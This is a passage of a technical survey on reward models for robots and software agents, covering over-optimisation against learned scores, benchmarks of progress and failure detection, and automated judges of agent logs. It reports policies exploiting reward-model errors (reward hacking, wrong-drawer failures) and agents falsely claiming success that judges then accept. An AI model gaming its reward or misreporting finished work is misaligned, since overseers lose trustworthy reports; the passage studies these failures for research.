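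Reinforcement learning keeps changing the agent's behaviour to raise the score, whereas weighting demonstrations uses the score to choose among things people have already done. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising against a learned score in language models. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels. As a policy trained on a proxy moved away from its starting behaviour, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

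Their formula for the gold score, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates, is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the trained policy's behaviour differs from the starting policy's, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far whatever the constants. A team that trains well past the peak can therefore lose everything it gained in gold score while the reward model's score is still rising.

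The curve's general shape matters more than its exact formula. The 2024 paper finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fits those results about as well as the formula does. The formula also doesn't give the number of judgements needed to postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

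### More success and more wrong drawers

A team that also measures task success would notice the decline in Gao's experiments. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that measuring task success does not reveal. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer was partly open. Luo's team trained the policy on 5,040 attempts with a frozen reward model, then counted outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers.

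| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The failure also appeared when the team ran the policies on a real arm without further training. There, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on task completion. With 120 attempts per reward, the difference between the two trained versions could plausibly be from 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rates rose under both rewards.

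Robometer's accuracy on the starting policy's attempts did not reveal this problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in 83% of the failures the robot achieves little, and Robometer scores successes above these about 91% of the time. It scores successes above the other 17%, the wrong-drawer failures, only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The average, $0.83\times0.91+0.17\times0.54=0.85$, mostly reflects the easy cases.

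Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a standard formula. If training maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, an attempt $\tau$ with score $r(\tau)$ ends up with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. As a simplification, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its kind. With $1/\beta=2$, successes grow from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of attempts in which little happened. The reward model ranks the outcomes correctly on average, and training still amplifies the wrong one.

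If wrong-drawer attempts get the highest scores, strong training eventually favours them even over successes, and the success rate falls, as it did in Gao's experiments. This happened in both runs of one restricted version of the drawer experiment.

The team used the same reasoning to predict, before training, how another task would go: stacking a red cube that sat next to a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the target and decoy competed directly, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. The team predicted that training would go wrong in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it fell to zero.

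### Behaviour that people would reject

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, look at behaviour that, unlike the wrong-drawer failures, seems to satisfy the instruction but that a person would still reject. In one of their videos, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot knocks the lid into the bowl, but three reward models still give it high scores. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some outside the plate while two of the models raise their scores.

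The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress. Tian's team compared their scores with people's scores for real robot attempts in RoboArena. When people preferred one of two attempts at the same task, the models' scores favored the same attempt in 72–77% of cases for picking up and placing objects, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and reorienting objects, and to 52–62% for using tools.

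Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring procedure. The team summed each model's scores over all frames of an attempt, so a long attempt can get a higher total than a short one of the same quality. They also did not train a policy on these scores, so the study shows what the models overrate but not how far a robot would exploit those errors.

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of recorded failures. Robots that fail can damage themselves or their surroundings, and people who collect data for imitation discard failures, as Chen and colleagues did with serious mistakes in SARM. When Tian's team added videos of real failures to GVL's prompt, its rankings agreed better with people's and it made fewer false approvals. People can easily recognise these failures, so their judgements of a robot's own attempts could supply the examples of failure that successful demonstrations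 lack.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A penalty for leaving the starting policy limits how far training can go, and so how much damage a bad score can do, but it cannot make the score distinguish between drawers. In the simplified calculation above, halving the training pressure gives 23% successes and 18% wrong-drawer failures, so the penalty reduces both. Luo and colleagues likewise found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

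Another precaution is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both overrated wrong-drawer failures, giving them average scores of 0.61 and 0.95, compared with 0.32 and 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging the two models' scores would give 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.56 for all attempts, so training on the average should amplify the failure too.

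Luo and colleagues propose testing, before training, whether a reward model is likely to make failures more common. A person or a simulator labels the outcomes of 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, and the reward model scores them. If a recognisable kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The test was correct in all nine of their comparisons, seven of them predicted in advance. It only covers the categories in the labels, so somebody has to think of a failure before the test can detect it.

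They also corrected the reward without new labels. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method requires training in a simulator, and it hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a bowl that the instruction doesn't mention, the bowl is upright again in the images that Robometer scores.

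New judgements can correct mistakes that nobody predicted. In Cabi and colleagues' early rounds of training, policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for high scores given to undesired behaviour. An annotator then sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were typically enough. In example episodes of a stacking task, after the first round the robot picked up the block and dropped it, after the second it tried to stack the block, and after the third it succeeded. Each round also added recordings, so the improvement is not due to the new sketches alone.

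The most cautious use of a score is to filter demonstrations, as SARM and ARM do. Liang and colleagues argue that a score needs to be more accurate the more strongly training optimizes it, and the folding results fit this. The ReWiND score misclassified a quarter of the robot attempts in Chen's test, yet weighting demonstrations by it still beat plain cloning. A filter's mistakes also have a limited effect. If 1% of the demonstrated stretches show a bad action and the average weight is one half, giving all of them full weight raises their share of the total weight to only 2%. But the robot can learn only from what somebody has already demonstrated, so filtering does not help an expert who can judge a task but cannot demonstrate it.

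## Comparing scores with human records of what was achieved

One way to find a reward model's mistakes is to run it on recordings and compare its scores with what the robot achieved in them. This takes fewer resources than training a robot on the scores and waiting for it to misbehave. Somebody has to write down what the robot achieved, though, and the most common test avoids that work by comparing the scores with the time elapsed in the recording.

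### A test that a clock would pass

Value-order correlation measures how closely a model's score rises with elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A perfect result is 1. Lee and colleagues describe OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that uses this measure to compare 14 vision-language models on six tasks, with only successful demonstrations.

In the invented example below, a robot earns half the credit for picking up a duck and the other half for putting it on a shelf.

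| | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct score, smooth attempt | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Correct score, robot drops the duck and recovers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |

The clock gets a perfect result without using the video, and it would still end at 1 if the robot left the duck on the floor. A score that exactly matches what the robot achieved gets a worse result. The gap is largest when the robot drops the duck, which is when a progress score should be most useful.

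Liang and colleagues included such a clock in their comparison of 27 reward models and general AI models. The clock had a higher correlation than any of the models, although it gave every attempt the same final score and never registered a setback.

GVL shuffles a video's frames before its vision-language model scores them, so the model can't just count frames. Even when shuffled, though, a successful video contains few setbacks. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, GVL reached a correlation of 0.79 in Liang's comparison and detected 42% of the moments when the robot lost progress.

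### Writing down the task state

Liang's team built its own benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around a record of the task state, meaning which of the objective's conditions hold at each moment. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with five types of robot, three with one arm and two with two. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies attempt standard tasks, and the failures they show were not staged.

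There are far fewer attempts than videos, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and some videos appear again with a narrower instruction. The paper describes 73 attempts as over a third of the total, so the total must be less than 220.

For each task, the team lists what the instruction requires, such as a particular object in a particular place, and sets a rule for how long each requirement counts as met. A book on a shelf counts only while it stays there, but a required action still counts after the robot moves on. Annotators go through the recording frame by frame and time-stamp completions, failed attempts, losses and retries. AI models propose some of these events, and the annotators accept or reject them and add any the models missed. A program then applies the rules to the events to produce a score for every moment.

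In one recording, a robot is instructed to "put the books back". After 19.6 seconds, with two of four requirements met, it sweeps the shelved book and the shelf off the table, and the recorded score drops to 0. A parallel record, which keeps credit for completed actions, ends at 0.25.

The team chose recordings in which the usual signs of progress come apart from the task state, in four ways:

- The robot makes the right movement without the effect, for example by wiping the table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. A correct score ranks this below an attempt that has the effect.
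- The robot handles the wrong object, puts the right one in the wrong place or skips a required step. Each grasp and release may go perfectly, so the mistake only shows when one checks it against the instruction.
- The robot achieves something and later undoes it. The score should then fall.
- The camera misses the decisive moment, though another camera usually shows it. The model should report that it cannot judge, or at least become less certain.

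Ordinary test sets contain few examples of the first three and many unlabelled examples of the last. In RRM-Bench-1K, 374 videos show only part of what a person needs to judge the task, and another 28 show too little to judge it at all.

### Choosing among finished attempts

The 27 evaluators are 19 versions of specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a model called Jev that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The general models were either shown two neighbouring images and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal, or shown the whole sequence and asked to score each image.

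In 28 tasks, some attempts ended closer to completion than others, and the models' final scores often identified the most complete one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, when it received the whole sequence, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks. Jev and a specialised model called Flora-Rewarder each did so in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. The difference between 85% and 75% is only about three tasks, so it is weak evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol is better. TOPReward, which uses a pretrained model without further training, did worse than chance at 38%.

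The scores also worked as a filter for complete attempts. Among the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores, all would be complete using Robometer's scores and 93% using RoboReward's, compared with 47% in a tenth chosen at random.

A filter can still let through failures in which the robot made an ineffective movement or broke a constraint. Liang's team took 34 such attempts and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task. The count was one for Flora-Rewarder, two for GPT-6.1 Sol, three for Robometer and 17 for VLAC-Cut, a specialised model trained on videos with labelled setbacks and recoveries.

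Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one in Luo and colleagues' experiments, so its result here is better than one would expect. Both results can be true because the 34 failures come from different tasks. It would be worth testing Robometer on drawer tasks before using it for them.

### Noticing a setback

Rewarding an agent at every step requires a score that changes at the right moments. Liang's team sampled the videos once a second and kept the 17,381 steps where the recorded task state rose or fell. Only 1,702 of these were falls, so a model that always predicted a rise would be right 90% of the time.

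For this reason the team reports an F1 score for falls. Let precision $P$ be the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall $R$ the share of real falls that the model predicted. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high. The model that always answers "rising" gets 0.

With a single camera, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 for detecting falls, 0.366, when it received the whole sequence. For every 100 real falls, it caught 24 and raised about 9 false alarms. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model, with an F1 of 0.272. For every 100 real falls, it caught 27 but raised about 70 false alarms.

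The table compares some of the evaluators on three measures. The ranking column gives the share of pairs of attempts that the final scores order correctly, minus the share they order incorrectly.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of final results | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (whole sequence) | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
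| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

These measures diverge most clearly for RoboReward, which filters finished attempts very well but has only five grades and gives the same output on 73% of the steps. Most specialised models instead fluctuate too much. The median one lowers its score on a quarter of the steps where the robot is making progress.

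Liang and colleagues conclude that no evaluator tracks falls reliably. I think that is right, but the way they keep the record makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The program grants provisional credit while a robot is attempting something and withdraws it if the attempt fails. These withdrawals account for 863 of the falls, just over half. If a reward model gives no credit until the robot succeeds, its score doesn't change when an attempt fails, and the test counts this as a miss. Withholding credit until the robot succeeds seems a defensible way to score an attempt, even if it differs from the benchmark's.

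The misses on the 704 falls that follow a drop or a failed release are harder to excuse. General models that received the whole sequence detected between 12% and 39% of these falls.

The general models did even worse when the robot put something in the wrong place. In one recording, it releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 climbs to full progress. The recordings contain 54 falls of this kind. Given the whole sequence, the models detected at most 6% of them. Given pairs of images, the best model detected 35%, but it predicted falls nearly as often everywhere else, so this was close to guesswork. Unlike a dropped object, which looks like a setback whatever the instruction was, a product in the wrong basket looks like success to anyone who hasn't read the instruction.

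Another test measured directly whether the models use the instruction. If a robot has put back only the red one of two books, "put the red book back" is complete but "put the books back" is half done, so the same image should score higher under the narrower instruction. The general models scored it higher in 68% to 90% of such cases when they received the whole sequence. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialised model that compares pairs of images, did so in only 29% to 38%. Their scores seem to depend more on how the scene looks than on the instruction.

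The models were better at detecting that an achievement had been undone. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, and one version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting falls in general, detected 15% of them. But the benchmark has only 66 such falls, from seven attempts, so one or two unusual recordings could change these figures a lot.

On attempts that included a setback or ended incomplete, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state. This is only a slight sign that the evaluators learned to track time instead of progress, because the typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05.

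### When the camera misses the decisive moment

In another recording, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gives a final score of 1.00 from the front camera's video but 0.04 from the wrist camera's. The wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and never shows the bottle opener going in. The low score is a reasonable guess from that view, but an agent rewarded with that score would learn nothing from its success.

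Liang's team compared full and reduced views of the same attempts. The reduced view made the predicted directions less accurate for 24 of 26 evaluators. None of the interfaces let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient.

The team also tested 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. Given pairs of images, six of the seven general models still answered "closer to the goal" on 55% to 99% of the steps. However, the prompt allowed only two answers, closer or further away, and told the model to pick one even if the images were ambiguous. When the same models scored whole sequences, their scores stayed almost flat. The test counted this as an error, although it is about the best answer available for such videos. The experiment therefore shows that these interfaces lack an "I can't tell" option, but not whether the models would use one.

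Unlike a human rater, the network that replaces the rater can't decline to judge, so it may give a low score because the robot's arm blocked the camera, not because the robot failed. Training will then discourage whatever the robot was doing at that moment.

More cameras help if the model can combine them. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments on recordings with three synchronised cameras, its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. The specialised models with separate inputs for several cameras also improved, and did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with one good view alone.

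### Why other benchmarks give different numbers

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for assessing robots and reports much better results for specialised models. Its benchmark, RoboPulse++, has 700 attempts at 275 tasks, some on real robots and some simulated. Annotators divided the attempts into 2,244 stretches and labelled each by whether progress was rising or falling.

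Robo-Dopamine reached an F1 of 0.63 for falls there, and no general model got above 0.37. On RRM-Bench-1K, Robo-Dopamine got between 0.20 and 0.24 with one camera and the general models came out ahead. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

- RoboPulse++ ignores the first two and last two seconds of every stretch, where the direction is hardest to judge. RRM-Bench-1K scores every change.
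- RoboPulse++ averages the continuous scores of specialised models over five frames, which removes much of their fluctuation. It does not do this for general models.
- Robo-Dopamine has inputs for three cameras. In the single-camera tests on RRM-Bench-1K, it received the same image three times. With different cameras its F1 rose to as much as 0.32.
- The general models in RoboPulse++ are older, with GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-6.1 Sol.

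F1 also depends on how common falls are, so F1 scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model. The recall and accuracy figures for RoboPulse++ imply that about a fifth of its scored steps were falls, twice the share in RRM-Bench-1K. Suppose a model detects half of all falls and labels one rise in ten as a fall. Its F1 is 0.41 if 9.8% of the steps are falls, 0.52 if 19% are, and 0.63 if rises and falls are equally common. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used equal numbers of rises and falls in the 1,800 pairs of moments that make up RoboPulse, the forerunner of RoboPulse++.

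Yuheng Ji, who leads the toolkit project, is one of the developers of Robo-Dopamine, which may also matter. Liang's less favourable result is a useful check from another group, though the project's procedures may still be fair.

The benchmarks' headline numbers understate how much they agree. In both, falls are harder to detect than rises, and the best F1 for rises on RoboPulse++ is 0.92. Robometer also does well in both when a setback undoes an earlier achievement. On RoboPulse++ cases where the direction depends on what happened before, it detected 90% of falls, compared with 41% for Robo-Dopamine. Robometer processes a series of images together, so it is more likely to detect that the robot has lost something it had achieved.

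Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) instead staged the setbacks in *RoboValue*. Operators remotely controlled robots through 35 tasks, 15 of them simulated, and made a mistake on purpose. In some recordings they corrected it, in some they tried and failed, and in the rest they continued without trying to correct it. The three versions start from the same kind of error, so comparing them shows whether a score rises because the robot fixed the problem or merely because it tried. Natural failures seldom come in such matched sets, but staged ones may look less like the mistakes of a trained policy.

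RoboValue's results are consistent with Liang's. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly to setbacks, and even strong models had difficulty recognising a successful recovery. These weaknesses remained when the robot or the surroundings changed. RoboValue also includes attempts that complete the same steps in different valid orders, and the models did not credit a step consistently across them.

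Lee's RoboRewardBench cannot reveal any of these problems, because it compares only one grade per attempt with a human-checked grade. RoboReward leads that benchmark but comes last among the specialised models on falls in RRM-Bench-1K.

### Which uses the accuracy permits

The measured accuracy is good enough for choosing among finished attempts and for filtering recordings before a policy learns from them. Both uses depend only on the order of the final scores, and a filter can discard good attempts as long as it keeps few bad ones. The strongest evaluators meet this standard on average, but not for every kind of failure.

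Scores can also help to compare policies. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, the team counted an attempt as successful if Robo-Dopamine's progress score ever reached 1. Across nine policies on real robots, the resulting success rates differed from the official ones by 1.3 percentage points on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the policies succeeded in only about 4% of attempts, so calling every attempt a failure would have been off by about 4 points. But the two rankings of the policies were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96. (The rule would also count an attempt as successful if the robot reached the goal and then undid its work.)

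Live monitoring is harder than scoring an attempt afterwards, because an alarm cannot use later footage. GPT-6.1 Sol got its best single-camera result when it saw the whole video. When it saw only two neighbouring images, its F1 for falls was 0.340. For every 100 falls, it caught 36 and raised about 73 false alarms.

Paying a reward at every step is riskier still, as VLAC-Cut illustrates. When the task state rises, its score rises 92% of the time and falls 8% of the time. When the task state falls, its score falls only 27% of the time and rises 72% of the time. If each change in the score pays +1 or −1, gaining some progress and losing it again earns an average of

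$$(0.92-0.08)+(0.72-0.27)\approx 1.3,$$

when it should earn nothing. Real scores change by varying amounts, and these averages cover many kinds of setback, so the result for any particular loop could be better or worse. But the reason for paying changes in the score was that a robot could not profit by dropping a duck and picking it up again. That protection works only if the score falls when the duck does.

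## Agents that use software, in tests and in deployment

An agent that browses the web, operates a desktop or writes code leaves a fuller record than a robot. The log of an episode contains the instruction, every action, and the software's output as text or screenshots. It usually also contains the agent's written reasoning, including its assessment of whether it has finished. That reasoning can help whoever judges the log, but it isn't independent evidence.

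### From steps in a solution to steps in a task

Much of the work on judging language models step by step has been about mathematics. In 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels. To produce the labels, people read a language model's solutions to maths problems and rated individual steps positive, neutral or negative.

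Unlike the marks that DeepMind's raters placed on videos, these labels have no ambiguity about timing and distinguish a neutral step from one that nobody read. Raters stopped at the first wrong step because the rest of a solution depends on it. But an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on, so a label for an agent's step has to show how the step changed the chances of finishing the task.

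*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, builds its labels on this idea. It calls an action $a_i$ correct if

$$P(\text{success}\mid o_{i+1},a_i)>P(\text{success}\mid o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the screen before the action and $o_{i+1}$ the screen after it. If success is the only reward, the difference between the two sides is the advantage of the action, the quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues took live trainers to be reporting. The definition leaves open whose chances count. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet hardly matters to an agent that checks its work, but it ruins the attempt of one that doesn't.

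The team's annotators labelled 346 steps, 182 good and 164 bad, in attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a standard desktop benchmark. They largely left out redundant steps, which are hard to identify reliably. They looked for good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable, so the test is harder than judging a typical step.

The best single model, GLM-4.5V, classified 67.9% of these steps correctly. Calling every step good would have scored 52.6%. GLM-4.5V classified up to 82% of whole episodes correctly, which fits the expectation that outcomes are easier to judge than progress.

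The model's judgements also depended on how much of the log it received. With the log cut off at the step in question, GLM-4.5V accepted 89% of the good steps but caught only 44.5% of the bad ones. With the complete log, it accepted 66% of the good steps and caught 68% of the bad ones. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but seeing later steps may have helped the model catch bad ones, because a deceptive step often causes damage later.

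### Six experts and 1,302 web logs

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 attempts at web tasks, which ranged from shopping and posting on forums to updating schedules in business software. The experts knew the tasks and websites from their own research on web agents. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each attempt: whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. If they couldn't answer from the screenshots, they could open the website.

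To measure agreement, a second expert reviewed one agent's attempts on one of the five sets of tasks. The two experts agreed on whether an attempt had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. If both accepted about 42% of attempts, roughly the rate for this agent, they would agree 51% of the time by chance. The observed agreement is a little over three quarters of the way from 51% to 100%, which is good for this kind of work, but it covers only the question about success.

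Twelve automatic judges, all prompted language models, then assessed the same logs. None reached 70% precision, so the experts considered more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted to be failures. The scripts that normally score these tasks had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successes. One script rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name itself. Such errors can change how agents rank. On one set of tasks, the scripts ranked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above one based on GPT-4o, while the experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead.

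Many of the judges' mistakes came from believing the agent's account of what it had done. One agent was asked for the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another case, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge's explanation described a purchase.

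The question about side effects applies a standard that holds across tasks, like the playhouse raters' rule against knocking things over. Lù and colleagues report how a judge based on GPT-4o mini did on this question. Experts found side effects in only about 7% of the attempts it flagged, whether it received screenshots, the structure of the page, both or neither. The same judge was right 78% to 93% of the time when it reported that an agent was repeating actions without making progress. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so its failure on side effects doesn't show that current models would fail too.

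### Stronger judges that still accept unfinished work

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for verdicts on success with models from the first half of 2026. They collected 1,019 new attempts on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three annotators read each log in full, and two senior reviewers discussed the cases where the annotators disagreed. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per attempt in the final set. A correct answer still counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the software.

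Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 27 automatic judges, agreed with the human verdict in 89.7% of cases, but in only 69.7% of a subset of 284 difficult attempts. Since 70% of that subset are failures, a judge that rejected every attempt would do equally well, although Claude Opus 4.8 was about equally accurate on successes and failures. The annotators had disagreed on most of the 284, so they disagreed on at least one in seven attempts in the whole benchmark. Some of the judges' low accuracy on the subset may therefore reflect verdicts that people could reasonably dispute.

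In about two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges' reliance on the agent's text. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received moved accuracy by less than half a point. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so the agent's commentary seems to help judges on average, even though it misleads them when a failed attempt ends with a confident claim of success.

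An accuracy of almost 90% can still produce a poor reward. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successes and 11.1% of the failures. If those rates held for another agent with success rate $p$, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded would be

$$\frac{0.911\,p}{0.911\,p+0.111\,(1-p)}.$$

In the benchmark, where 43% of attempts succeed, 86% of the rewarded attempts are successes. That share would be 48% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and 14% for one that succeeds 2% of the time. An agent starting training on hard tasks would therefore earn most of its rewards for failed attempts.

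### When models label in the expert's place

Expert time limits how many attempts can be labelled. At 47 minutes per attempt, labelling 100,000 would take about 78,000 hours. Researchers have tried replacing most of this work with agreement between models, written verdicts from a smaller model, and repeated attempts at the same task.

*CUARewardBench* proposes taking three votes, one from a model with a single prompt and two from another model with two prompts, and giving a verdict only when all three agree. This allows a "can't tell" answer, which the robot evaluators lacked. Verdicts of success were right 89.8% of the time and verdicts of failure 93.3%, but the reported rates imply that about a third of the episodes received no verdict. Verdicts on single steps were right 82% to 85% of the time, but more than half of the steps received none. The attempts that did receive a verdict are probably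 the easier ones, and the team had not yet tested the method in training.

Judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. In the tests for *OSReward*, the leading judges tended to fail on the same attempts, and a majority vote among the best three beat the best single judge by only about a point. At least one judge was right on nearly every attempt, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

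*OSReward* had several strong judges assess each log and kept the logs with near-unanimous verdicts, about 85% of them, as training data. This produced almost 100,000 examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation. OS-Shepherd, a model with 9 billion parameters, learned to write both. Further training focused on failures that look like successes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
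| Accuracy, all attempts | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy, difficult attempts | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Failures caught, difficult attempts | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Successes recognised, difficult attempts | 97.7% | 66.3% |

On the difficult attempts, OS-Shepherd improved mainly by becoming stricter about what counted as success. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the last two rows, rose by only six points. It also became stricter on three older benchmarks whose tasks had not appeared in training. It caught more failures there but recognised slightly fewer successes, so its balanced accuracy hardly changed. The improvement on new tasks was mostly this added strictness, which is useful to an agent that tends to claim success too early.

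For a modest training run with 51,200 verdicts, the team estimates a cost of about $68 with OS-Shepherd and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. But agreement between the judge models cannot correct a mistake they all make. If they all accept an unfinished task, the training set records it as a success, with a written explanation.

### Averages over repeated attempts

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, obtains step scores without anybody, human or model, judging a step. His method, AgentPRM, has the agent attempt the same tasks many times, then looks up all attempts that reached a situation $s$ and took an action $a$ there. The score for the action is their average outcome,

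$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,$$

where $G(s,a)$ is the set of those attempts, $t$ the step at which attempt $\tau$ took the action, and $r_k$ the reward at step $k$, normally zero until the end. A network learns to predict these averages, and the agent then trains on its predictions.

Suppose an agent has to heat a mug. In eight attempts, it reaches the microwave with the mug in hand and opens the door, and six of these attempts succeed. In five others, it reaches the microwave with the mug but walks off to a shelf instead, and one succeeds. Ignoring the discount, opening the door scores 0.75 and walking off scores 0.2. These scores estimate the same chances of success that the annotators for *CUARewardBench* had to judge by eye.

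These estimates are rough, though. With eight attempts, the standard error of the 0.75 is about 0.15. The method also treats the whole history as part of the situation, so it pools two attempts only while they are identical. After an attempt diverges from the others, every later step is scored by that attempt's final outcome, apart from the discount, so a blunder followed by a recovery scores much like the steps around it. The method relies on the network to distinguish such steps, which it can do by comparing similar histories from different attempts.

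Choudhury tested AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to do household chores. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter model, had already been fine-tuned. Over three rounds of 10,000 attempts each, its success rate on 134 held-out games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. When Choudhury continued training on one learned score, success fell from 82% to 70% while the score kept rising, the same over-optimisation that appears with robots.

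An expert who labels a step can object to problems that the outcome doesn't reflect, such as an agent deleting somebody's file on the way to a correct answer. Scoring steps by their average outcome doesn't penalize the deletion. The average also depends on the agent's current skill, so a sensible step gets a low score if the agent regularly fails at what comes next. This method still needs somebody to supply a check for final success, and an environment where the agent can restart repeatedly. Restarting is easy in a text game, but on a live shopping website each attempt might place an order.

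### A critic trained on real coding sessions

Coding agents in everyday use produce many logs of conversations with real users, but few of those users say how satisfied they were. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such logs from OpenHands, an open platform for software agents. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declared itself finished.

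Programmers usually submit code changes as a pull request, which others review and may merge into the project. The records show whether the associated pull request was merged for only 6% of the segments. For 4%, they also show code survival, the share of the lines written in that segment that remained in the final merged version. If an agent wrote 200 lines and 150 survived, the segment scores 0.75.

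The other segments have no outcome, so the team labelled all of them with 24 features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, including complaints and requests to undo the work, and two describe technical failures outside the conversation or caused by the agent. Domain experts refined the list of features but did not judge the attempts themselves. OpenAI's model o3 labelled each segment, without access to the outcomes.

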